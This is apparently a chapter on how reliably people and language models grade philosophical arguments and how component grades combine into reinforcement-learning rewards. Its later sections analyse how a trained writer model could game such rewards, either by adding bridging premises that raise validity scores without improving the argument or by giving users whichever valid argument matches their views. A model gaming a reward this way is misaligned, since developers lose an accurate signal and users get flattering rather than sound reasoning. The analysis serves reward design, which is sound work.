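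A grader who also scores premises can detect the move, but has to interpret the new premise carefully. People often judge "if P, then C" by asking how likely C is supposing that P is true, which gives 0.6 rather than the material conditional's 0.64. The total is still 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), but the two readings can differ greatly when P is improbable. Suppose P is a rumour with a probability of 0.1, and C would have a probability of only 0.1 even if the rumour were true. The material conditional is false only when the rumour is true and C is false, which has a probability of 0.09, so the conditional has a probability of 0.91. A grader who looked at it alone would mark it as highly plausible, but it is plausible only because the rumour is probably false. To judge the inference, the grader should suppose that the rumour is true and ask how likely C would then be.

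### What a grader can still test

Although no procedure settles whether a philosophical premise is true, people who disagree about the conclusion can often settle something about it.

Many premises have a factual part. Singer's claim that money given to famine relief would prevent someone from starving depends partly on what relief funds do, so a grader can compare it with records of where the money went and who survived. If the funds never reached the refugees, the premise is false whatever anyone thinks about morality. Even if the records support it, people can disagree about how much evidence is enough, and records can't establish whether the donor's new coat is morally significant.

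A grader can also work out what a general premise implies about particular cases. For example, the principle that we ought to do whatever saves the most lives implies that we ought to push a man off a footbridge if doing so would kill only him and stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Anyone can therefore verify that a writer who defends the principle and also condemns pushing has contradicted themselves. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 56.0% said not to push and 22.0% said to push. When the only way to save the five was to turn the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, 63.4% said to turn it.

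But a writer who accepts that we ought to push hasn't contradicted themselves, and can reply that the principle is more plausible than our reaction to the case. The survey found no consensus on how much such reactions count. About half the respondents (49.5%) included intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29.0% rejected it. Even strong agreement about a case may not settle the premise it is meant to support. Most respondents (76.9%) would not enter a machine that gave them a life of ideal experiences, while 13.3% would. To use this case against the view that pleasure is the only good, a writer also needs the claim that refusing isn't irrational, and those who refuse could be mistaken.

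Another test is whether a premise has support that doesn't depend on the conclusion. Wright (2002), in *Antisceptics Simple and Subtle*, calls an argument cogent if it could rationally persuade someone who doubts its conclusion. A valid argument isn't cogent if readers must accept the conclusion before they can count the grounds for its premises as good. For example, someone might argue that a prophet speaks the truth because a holy book vouches for him, when the only reason to trust the book is that the prophet wrote it. A grader can look for the reasons offered for a premise and ask whether an undecided reader could accept them. The grader can definitely establish that a writer has offered no reasons, but independent reasons may still be weak, and whether they are independent can itself be controversial. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about Moore's proof of an external world from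 the existence of his hands. Wright thinks that reflecting on the proof may encourage scepticism, while Pryor thinks Moore gains justification from it.

Finally, a grader can check whether opponents accept the premise by reading what they have written, as with any other attributed view. An argument for vegetarianism that starts from the wrongness of causing needless pain has an advantage over one that starts from animal rights, because many meat-eaters already agree that causing needless pain is wrong. But opponents may share a false premise, or reject a true one just because they see what it implies. They may also agree with the wording but disagree about which pain is needless. Writers often claim that everyone accepts their premise, whether they admit it or not. Lycan asks "Who says we all accept the premise?" in reply to some philosophers who make this claim about the premises of scepticism.

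A grader can use these tests to score a premise's plausibility, and other graders might give similar scores. But someone who rejects the conclusion wouldn't have to accept the premise just because the graders agree.

### Significance

Writers can often make their premises more plausible by making the conclusion less significant. Singer could have argued only that some rich people ought sometimes to give something to famine relief. Hardly anyone would reject the premises he needed for that, but the conclusion would require almost no one to change their behaviour. On Edgington's account, if one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as probable, so a writer who retreats to a weaker claim never becomes less likely to be right. A grader who rewarded only plausible premises and valid steps would therefore encourage writers to argue for truisms.

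A grader can check some parts of an argument's significance. One is what the conclusion rules out and whose views it contradicts. Singer's conclusion, for example, contradicts the belief of most affluent people that giving to famine relief is generous but optional. A literature search can show whether someone has already published the same argument, although it may miss a version that is worded differently. The grader can also check whether an essay's stated conclusion matches the one its argument supports. A writer may claim to refute consequentialism with an argument that applies to only one version of it.

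Philosophers differ about what they are trying to achieve, so they may also differ about how much an argument matters. Bourget and Chalmers asked which aim of philosophy is most important and let respondents choose several. Understanding was chosen by 55.8%, truth or knowledge by 42.2%, wisdom by 31.2%, goodness or justice by 22.7% and happiness by 12.6%. Someone who cares most about justice may value a modest argument about famine relief more than a brilliant one about the nature of time, while someone who cares most about understanding may prefer the argument about time, even if it doesn't affect what anyone does.

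Arguments with false premises can also teach us a lot. Michael Williams complained that Moore's reply, even if it refutes the sceptic, doesn't explain what is wrong with sceptical arguments. Lycan partly agrees, and recommends Gilbert Harman's project of collecting the most attractive sceptical arguments, deciding which premise of each to reject and why, and building a theory of knowledge from the answers. On this approach, a sceptical argument that fails may be worth more than a sound argument for something everybody already knew. Lycan still thinks rebutting the sceptic is an important achievement in itself. Two graders who agree that Moore succeeded could therefore give his reply very different marks for significance.

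## How reliably people and models grade each component

A proof or a countermodel can settle whether an argument is valid, but graders often decide just by reading the argument. Many then judge it valid because they believe its conclusion, or invalid because they don't. Psychologists call this a content effect or belief bias.

### Cigarettes and addiction

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students syllogisms (arguments whose two premises and conclusion relate three categories). Logic and belief conflicted in some of them. The table shows the versions about smoking and the percentage of students who accepted arguments of each type.

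| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
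| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The third argument has a simple countermodel. If the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and some cheap cigarettes aren't addictive, then both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Yet only two of the 24 students rejected an argument of this type. The students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the premises supported them. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, but most still rejected the valid argument. Overall, they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

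The experimenters had told the students to assume that everything they read was true, to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed, and to take their time. Each argument was in a news-style passage of about 80 words, so the students had to find the premises among irrelevant sentences, as an essay marker does.

The students also explained their answers aloud. Some seem to have reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, and they were much less biased, though not unbiased. Evans and colleagues interpreted other explanations as rationalisations of a verdict the student had already reached. A marker's written comments may therefore not show how they decided on the mark.

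Better instructions may not be enough to remove the bias. In one experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, it persisted even though the instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily. This result conflicted with that of an earlier experiment by Newstead and colleagues.

The students in the 1983 experiment had no experience with such tasks, and each judged only one argument of each type. A logic teacher who habitually looks for countermodels should do better, but the experiment included no logic teachers.

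The students presumably all thought that cigarettes are addictive. Philosophers disagree about which conclusions are believable, so a content effect would make them disagree about validity too. If the 1983 rates applied to an invalid argument for the existence of God, about 92% of theists but only 8% of atheists would call it valid. Validity would still be checkable, because a countermodel could show both groups that the argument is invalid, but their unaided verdicts would mostly reflect whether they believe in God.

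### The same effect in language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms. These covered all 64 combinations of premises that classical syllogisms allow, filled in with terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", which they call plausible, and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats", which they call implausible.

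To measure the content effect, the researchers compared a model's accuracy when plausibility favours the right verdict with its accuracy when plausibility favours the wrong one. If A is accuracy on each type of argument, then:

content effect = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

A score of 0 means plausibility has no overall influence on the verdicts, and a score of 1 means it determines them completely. The 1983 students would score ½ × [(0.92 − 0.46) + (0.92 − 0.08)] = 0.65.

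The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that two of the models got right, first when they answered at once and then when they reasoned step by step before answering.

| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
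| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Both models rejected about two in five valid arguments with implausible conclusions when they answered immediately. Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the content effect in Qwen3-14B. It greatly reduced the effect in Qwen2.5-32B, but that model still accepted more than one in eight invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the students' 0.65, because the students judged only two forms of syllogism, hidden in prose.

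Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". The difference is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the model's judgments of whether single statements were true or false.

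The two directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). As a control, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for two other yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a request is harmful, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the model's later layers often reversed the model's verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction often reversed its verdicts on plausibility. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

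The researchers also reduced the content effect by changing the models' activations. They added 1.5 times the difference between a model's average activations in the validity task and in the plausibility task at a selected layer. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, without loss of accuracy.

The similarity between the directions can't fully explain the content effect, because the directions were about as similar when models reasoned step by step, yet the effect was much smaller. The researchers don't know why models mix up the two properties. They suggest, but didn't test, that most valid arguments in training texts also have true premises, so training rarely requires a model to distinguish validity from truth.

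Graders may fail to judge components separately even when a rubric gives each its own heading. A developer who asks a model to score validity and plausibility separately may get two scores that partly measure the same thing, especially if the model answers without reasoning first.

### A shared task on content and form

SemEval, a series of competitions in language technology, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the content effect. Teams built systems to judge the validity of syllogisms in English and eleven other languages. One training example has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises: not all canines are fish, and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal.

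Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on their 500 English practice syllogisms. The model alone was right 84.2% of the time and had a content effect of 14.7 percentage points. When the model only translated the sentences into logical notation and a theorem prover gave the verdict, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3 points.

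In another variant, the model translated the sentences into formulas and then judged the formulas itself. Its accuracy dropped to 79.2% and its content effect rose to 20.2 points, both worse than when it judged the English sentences. The formulas still used English words as labels, as in "computer(x)", so the notation didn't hide the subject matter.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main English task. Their system used fixed rules and a language model to identify each syllogism's form, then looked it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. No such list exists for the arguments in philosophical essays.

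Few of the competing systems showed a clear content effect. SemEval's formula ignores the direction of each difference in accuracy, so random mistakes can't cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased system that is right 98% of the time would still appear to have a content effect of about 2.3 points on the 191-argument test set. When they compared the submissions with simulated unbiased systems, only four in the main task had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. But a test this small could easily miss a modest bias.

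Bertolazzi, Kartáč and their colleagues tested models of up to about 32 billion parameters as judges of validity. The leading commercial models of 2026 are far more capable and may show a smaller content effect, especially if they reason before answering.

The competition also shows that an answer key is hard to write even for validity. The system that Kartáč and colleagues built disagreed with the key on 21 of the 500 practice arguments. In ten of these cases the key was wrong. For instance, it marked this argument as invalid: all animals are flightless and every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that aren't flightless. Another nine depended on how to read a sentence or which definition of a valid syllogism to use, and the remaining two were clear mistakes by the system.

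One ambiguous argument had the premises "It is not true that any flower is a plant" and "All things that are roses are flowers", and the conclusion that some roses are not plants. If the first premise means that no flower is a plant, the conclusion follows, as long as roses exist. If it means only that not every flower is a plant, the conclusion doesn't follow, because all the roses could be among the flowers that are plants.

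### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

Most philosophical questions have no answer key, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* rates arguments instead of conclusions. It is easier to judge whether an objection to utilitarianism is good than whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, especially if the reader knows what the theory's defender has already said. For example, the objection that utilitarianism fails when there are infinite amounts of happiness is almost irrelevant to someone who explicitly defends it only for finite cases.

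The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Earlier datasets mostly had crowd workers give a single score to arguments of one or two sentences. Here, experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
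- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: what proportion of the critique is true;
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means;
- dead weight: how much of the critique contributes nothing;
- single issue: whether the critique sticks to one objection;
- overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Some of these instructions ask raters to check claims, and others ask for their opinion. When grading correctness, raters should verify logical and mathematical claims as far as is practical. For claims about what is intuitive, they combine their own reaction with a guess about other people's. An appeal to authority adds nothing to the strength score, so a critique of dualism that says only that most philosophers reject it would score 0 for strength.

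Emery Cooper, the main rater, rated nearly all the critiques. The researchers measured how much other raters' ratings differed from hers with a loss that is 0 for identical ratings and at most 1. Usually, half of the loss comes from the difference in overall scores, a fifth from the difference in centrality multiplied by strength, and the rest from the other four dimensions. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 on smaller sets, and GPT-5's ratings also differed more from Cooper's than theirs did.

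These losses measure distance from one person's judgments, which could be wrong. GPT-5 was the best model in the study, but it dates from August 2025, so newer models may come closer to the experts.

The team also examined human error in the ratings. Four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Their first ratings differed from the average of everyone's final ratings by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. The comparison favours the humans, since their own ratings are part of the average and they had talked to each other.

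Even without discussion, Cooper reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077 by checking her own work. She could consult the best models' verdicts while checking, but felt that they helped much less than looking again. Asking human markers to mark everything twice might therefore produce better grades.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. It goes roughly like this:

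1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The argument is valid. One critique accepts this but objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

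The experts' verdict is easy to defend because the first premise only states what somebody believes. It could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, because Aunt Dahlia could be mistaken. The premise contains the word "ought", but it doesn't state that anybody ought to do anything. Opus 4 correctly wrote that the premise describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive", but then wrongly claimed that it has hidden normative content.

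Another critique in the dataset attacks the second premise instead. The argument works only if that premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same three experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

A defender of the argument could still reply that in a world without obligations, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs could be true as long as she had none about what people ought to do. The second premise therefore passes the same test as the first, and only the two premises together imply an obligation. Philosophers could argue about whether a claim of the form "if she believes it, it is so" counts as moral. The experts' agreement is good evidence that the second critique is far better than the first, but it doesn't prove that the second critique succeeds.

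Opus 4 made a mistake about something fairly checkable. A possible case was enough to show that the first premise makes no moral claim, so the check didn't depend on moral intuitions or on how important the argument is. Models can therefore fail at the parts of grading that have a procedure because they don't carry it out.

### What the experts disagreed about

If checkable components are easier to grade, the experts should have had less trouble with correctness than with strength, and the evidence partly supports this. Large disagreements about correctness often arose because raters had roughly guessed how much of a critique was true, and discussion usually resolved them easily. But raters also largely agreed about the strength of one critique, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right.

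However, splitting a judgement into parts can create new disagreements. One position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because they can vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique of this position is that someone who likes A and B almost equally and hates C may still have to think strategically. If C is sure to lose and B might beat A, this person should vote only for A. Four raters gave the critique similar overall scores, between 0.27 and 0.35, but their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

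Cooper gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. A rater identified only as "LF", either Lukas Finnveden or Lukas Gloor, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of these scores are 0.34 and 0.32, so the two raters agreed about how much the critique damages the position, but not about whether it refutes a minor claim or weakens a more important one. Often nothing in a critique shows which is right, so the researchers compare only the products. A rubric that rewarded strength alone would depend on a distinction that even these experts couldn't draw consistently.

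The raters discussed their large disagreements on the 52 shared critiques and narrowed most of them to differences of 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. In one, the raters interpreted a text differently and still found each other's readings implausible.

Another disagreement was about an intuition. The position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to do so. The four raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

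In the third case, the raters disagreed about whether the position already accounted for the objection. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and relocate households if quotas fail. The critique's objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes compulsory relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices and thinks the benefits are worth it. One rater gave the critique 0.13 overall and another gave it 0.70.

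Across the dataset, the researchers found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than intuitions or views about the final conclusion. This complicates the division between checkable and uncheckable components. Intuitions mainly affect premise plausibility, where disagreement is expected, but graders must interpret a text before they can check anything in it. They need to know what "any flower" means to judge whether an argument is valid, and which principle Singer relies on to judge whether a critic has reported him fairly. Graders who read a text differently can therefore give different scores for validity or attribution, even if they would agree on every check once they agreed on the reading.

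Under the rubric, raters should judge a critique of an ambiguous position mainly by the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so a strong critique may have to refute several readings. This makes the scoring more uniform, but raters still have to decide which readings are plausible. Vague critiques cause a similar problem, because an expert can easily read a good objection into a few imprecise words. Models sometimes made a correct point but then explained it in a way that showed no understanding of it, and the raters disagreed about how much credit to give.

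Missing context also makes grading harder. One position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position is that only the newborn is made worse off, since the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this critique convincing at first, but philosophers have published objections to the moral view behind it. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique by how convincing it would seem to a new reader or in light of those objections.

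The raters worked together and may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject. The researchers acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. For example, a group that included committed theists and atheists might have argued more about intuitions and less about interpretation.

Nobody seems to have asked the same graders to score validity, attribution and premise plausibility in the same philosophical essays. The average kappa of 0.73 for checking medical quotations and the losses in this dataset measure different things on different texts, so we can't use them to tell which component people grade most reliably.

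### Models as judges of argument quality

For many purposes, a judge only needs to tell which of two critiques is better. The dataset can be used to test this by comparing critiques of the same position. When a model ranks two critiques in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between their human ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.3 gives a loss of 0.6, compared with only 0.02 for critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43. The average loss was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.173 for random guessing. A few small models did no better than random guessing.

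Models did worse when their exact scores mattered. Measured by squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, only a few of the best models beat giving every critique the same overall score of a little over 0.3. This is partly due to poor calibration, since a model that understands the critiques can still do badly if its scores are too extreme. These errors would still matter to a developer who used the raw scores as a reward.

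Letting models think for longer hardly helped. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The standard prompt for rating critiques already included an instruction to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The result therefore need not conflict with the large benefit of step-by-step reasoning on syllogisms. The researchers guess that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that the skill doesn't transfer to philosophy.

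Even the better results may overstate how well models judge arguments. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long expert-written ones are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising whether a model or an expert wrote a critique. That shortcut wouldn't help it compare several attempts by the same model.

Other researchers already use agreement with these experts to measure models' ability. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) trained models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources, and included the dataset among its tests for side effects on the models' reasoning. This use is reasonable while models still make mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia. But a model that gave the second critique a middling score because it accounted for the defender's reply would lose points.

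## Combining the grades and using them as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number as the reward, so a developer who wants to train on separate grades for validity, attribution and premises has to combine them. The formula can determine which of two essays gets the higher reward, even when the graders agree on every component.

### Two essays about famine relief

Suppose two essays discuss whether affluent people should give to famine relief. Essay X argues that we have obligations only to people we have made agreements with, that the affluent have made no agreement with famine victims, and that they therefore owe them nothing. Its inferences are valid and its quotations are accurate, but the premise about agreements is hard to believe because it implies that parents owe nothing to their newborn baby. Essay X scores 1 for validity, 1 for attribution and 0.2 for premises.

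Essay Y starts from claims that most readers accept, for example that relief funds save lives and that affluent people buy things they would hardly miss. It concludes that everyone in a rich country ought to give away a tenth of their income, which doesn't follow. Two of its five inferences have gaps like this, and one of its ten reports of other authors' views is wrong. Y scores 0.6 for validity (the share of its inferences that are valid), 0.9 for attribution and 0.8 for premises.

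| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of validity and attribution | 1.00 | 0.75 | X |
| Average of all three | 0.73 | 0.77 | Y |
| Product of all three | 0.20 | 0.43 | Y |
| Premise score if validity is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Y |
| Premise score if validity is at least 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0 | X |
| Separate grades | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | Neither |

Most teachers would probably prefer Y, because its author could fix the worst gap by claiming less, while X needs a different argument. Y also has the higher average across all three grades, but the essays would have tied if the grader had given X's premises 0.3 instead of 0.2, and even experts often differ by more than 0.1 on how plausible a premise is. If the grades are multiplied instead, X's premises would have to score more than 0.43 for X to win.

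An average can also weight the components unequally. Let w be the weight on premises, and let validity and attribution share the rest equally. X then scores 1 − 0.8w and Y scores 0.75 + 0.05w, so Y wins only if w is more than about 0.29. A developer who thinks premises deserve a quarter of the marks will therefore train a model to write like X, and one who thinks they deserve a third will train it to write like Y. They can't settle this disagreement with a proof or by looking something up, because the right weight depends on how much each component matters.

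### The usual formula

Developers who train models with rubrics usually take a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the reward r for a response with k criteria as:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if a language model acting as judge decides that the response meets the criterion, and 0 if not. Each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with different numbers of criteria. In the paper's experiments on medicine and science, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Another model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Someone could also write criteria for an essay on Singer, but they would have no reference answer on whether his principle is true.

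The formula can give premises very little weight when most of the criteria are checkable. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to validity, consistency, accurate quotation and plausible premises. An essay with absurd premises can still earn 3/4. If the developer adds a criterion for page numbers, the same essay can earn 4/5. Checkable criteria are easy to think of, so a developer can keep adding them and reduce the weight of premises without ever deciding that premises matter little.

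*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) gives every hard rule one weight and every principle another, so a developer can raise the weight on principles when hard rules outnumber them. With four hard rules at a weight of 1, a single principle about premises would need a weight of 4 to count for half the score.

Rubrics can also contain negative criteria, such as "misquotes a source" or "contradicts itself". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scoring method that gives a response credit for every fault it avoids. If a rubric has two positive criteria and these two negative ones, all weighted equally, a blank page scores 0.5 because it avoids both faults. A cautious essay that says almost nothing would score about the same.

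*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids this. Only positive criteria earn credit, so a blank page would score 0. A confirmed pitfall cancels both that credit and the credit for a correct answer. But this veto is harsh when the fault is small. If any inaccurate report triggered it, Y would lose everything for one mistake in ten.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This method did best overall in their experiments, and they say that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Its serious disadvantage for philosophy is that a single mark doesn't show how much weight the judge gave each component. A judge biased against an argument's conclusion could lower the mark without having to report whether it found a flaw in the reasoning.

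### What a writer would do to raise each score

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the combined score a "training-time proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for the quality the developer wants. To judge how good a proxy it is, we have to ask what a writer model would do if the score were its only objective, which ranking two finished essays doesn't reveal.

If only validity and attribution counted, the writer could get a perfect score for any conclusion by adding whatever premises it needed and quoting accurately or not at all. X already has a perfect score, so its author would have no reason to look for a better premise.

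An average of all three components rewards the same improvement equally wherever it occurs, so the writer would start with whichever component is easiest to raise. Under a pass mark, it would do just enough to pass and then work only on whatever counts after that. Under a product, a small improvement raises the reward most when it is in the weakest component. Raising the premise grade by 0.1 adds 0.1 to X's product but only 0.054 to Y's. However, a single zero makes the whole product zero, so if a grader gave the historian's argument about the two manuscripts 0 for validity, its other marks would make no difference.

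Separate grades give the writer no single score to raise, but they are hard to train on. The developer could reward an essay only when it beats another on at least one component and loses on none. That would leave many pairs unranked, including X and Y.

Now suppose Y's author adds a bridging premise to each of the two faulty inferences. Validity rises from 0.6 to 1, but the argument is no better, so its total score ought to stay the same or fall. Whether it does depends on how far the grader lowers the premise score:

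| Premise score after the change | Validity and attribution only | Average of all three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before: 0.8) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

If the grader overlooks the bridging premises, adding them raises the score under every rule. A score that leaves out premise plausibility rises whatever the grader thinks of them. The average rises as long as the premise score stays above 0.4, and the product rises as long as it stays above 0.48. The product is a little harder to exploit, but it still relies on the grader to examine the new premises closely.

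### The argument for displacement

The worry that training on checkable components would move faults into the premises is itself an argument, so we can write it out and test it:

1. A writer can make an argument valid at almost no cost.
2. There are valid, consistent and accurately sourced arguments for opposite answers to most philosophical questions.
3. A model trained on a reward learns the cheapest available ways of raising it.
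4. If the reward covers only checkable components, implausible premises don't lower it.
5. Conclusion. A model trained on such a reward will move its faults from its inferences into its premises.

The bridging premise is the evidence for premise 1. A developer can make bridging premises harder to add by rejecting those that merely restate the inference, but the model could still supply a false generalisation, which looks much more like a legitimate premise.

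Two essays about killing pigs illustrate premise 2. The first argues that it is wrong to kill any animal that wants to go on living, that pigs want to go on living, and that it is therefore wrong to kill pigs. The second argues that killing is wrong only if the victim could have agreed to a rule against it, that pigs can't agree to rules, and that it therefore isn't wrong to kill pigs. Both arguments are valid and neither contradicts itself, so a grader who marked only validity and consistency would give both full marks. The reward would then not influence which conclusion the model defends. If another part of its training favoured agreeing with the user, the model could give the first argument to users who object to killing pigs and the second to users who don't.

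Checking consistency across essays would catch a model that did this, since its conclusions contradict each other. The model would have to settle on one conclusion, but the check wouldn't help it pick the right one.

Premise 3, which is about how training works, is less certain. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and reinforced the better ones. If none of a model's attempts contained a bridging premise, training would have none to reinforce. A model that often reasons well might repair an inference properly just as easily. Once every attempt is valid, they all get the same validity score, so the score can't push the model towards bad premises or away from them.

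Premise 4 is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model could repair some faults and move others, and a model whose inferences were already valid would have none to move. The premises support the weaker conclusion that nothing in the reward prevents displacement. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it occurs.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an agent who does several tasks, some of which the principal can measure much better than others. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes their example of a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore lead to better teaching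 than a bonus.

A small version of the model shows when this happens. Let v be the effort a writer puts into validity and p the effort it puts into premises. Suppose the total cost of effort is:

½v² + ½p² + kvp

The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. Only validity earns a reward, but the writer also has some other motive, of strength m, for working on premises. It keeps adding effort there until the benefit of a little more, m, equals the extra cost, p + kv. So:

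p = m − kv

A larger reward for validity increases v, the effort a writer puts into validity, and the sign of k determines what happens to p, the effort put into premises. Let m be 1, so a writer who puts no effort into validity puts 1 unit into premises. If the reward raises v to 1 and k is 0.5, effort on premises falls to 0.5. If k is −0.5, it rises to 1.5, even though that effort isn't rewarded. If k is 0, it stays at 1.

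Economists call the tasks substitutes when k is positive. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that effort on one task then increases the marginal cost of effort on the other. When k is negative, the tasks are complements, and effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. The model therefore predicts that rewarding validity alone will do harm if validity and good premises compete for effort, and will help if working on one makes the other easier.

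Either could be true of philosophical writing. An essay limited to a thousand words has less room to defend its premises if it uses six hundred to spell out each inference, and a model with a limit on its reasoning faces the same tradeoff. But a writer who works out exactly what an argument needs will find it easier to see which premise is weakest. If Y's author noticed that the argument needs the claim "everyone in a rich country can spare a tenth of their income", they might think of people who can't, and limit the conclusion to those who can.

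That benefit depends on the writer doing the work. Economists distinguish productive effort from window dressing, which improves the measured result without producing anything of value. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) treats window dressing as completely wasteful for everyone except the agent. Adding a bridging premise fits that description. It takes almost no effort, so it hardly reduces the effort left for working on the premises, but it doesn't teach the writer anything about them.

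Premises can get worse in two ways. The writer may relabel a gap as a premise, which leaves the total doubt unchanged, as in the calculation about the manuscripts. Or it may neglect the premises it already had, which adds new faults and is the case the model of competing tasks describes. Someone who finds more bad premises after training should check which happened, because only neglect makes the arguments worse overall.

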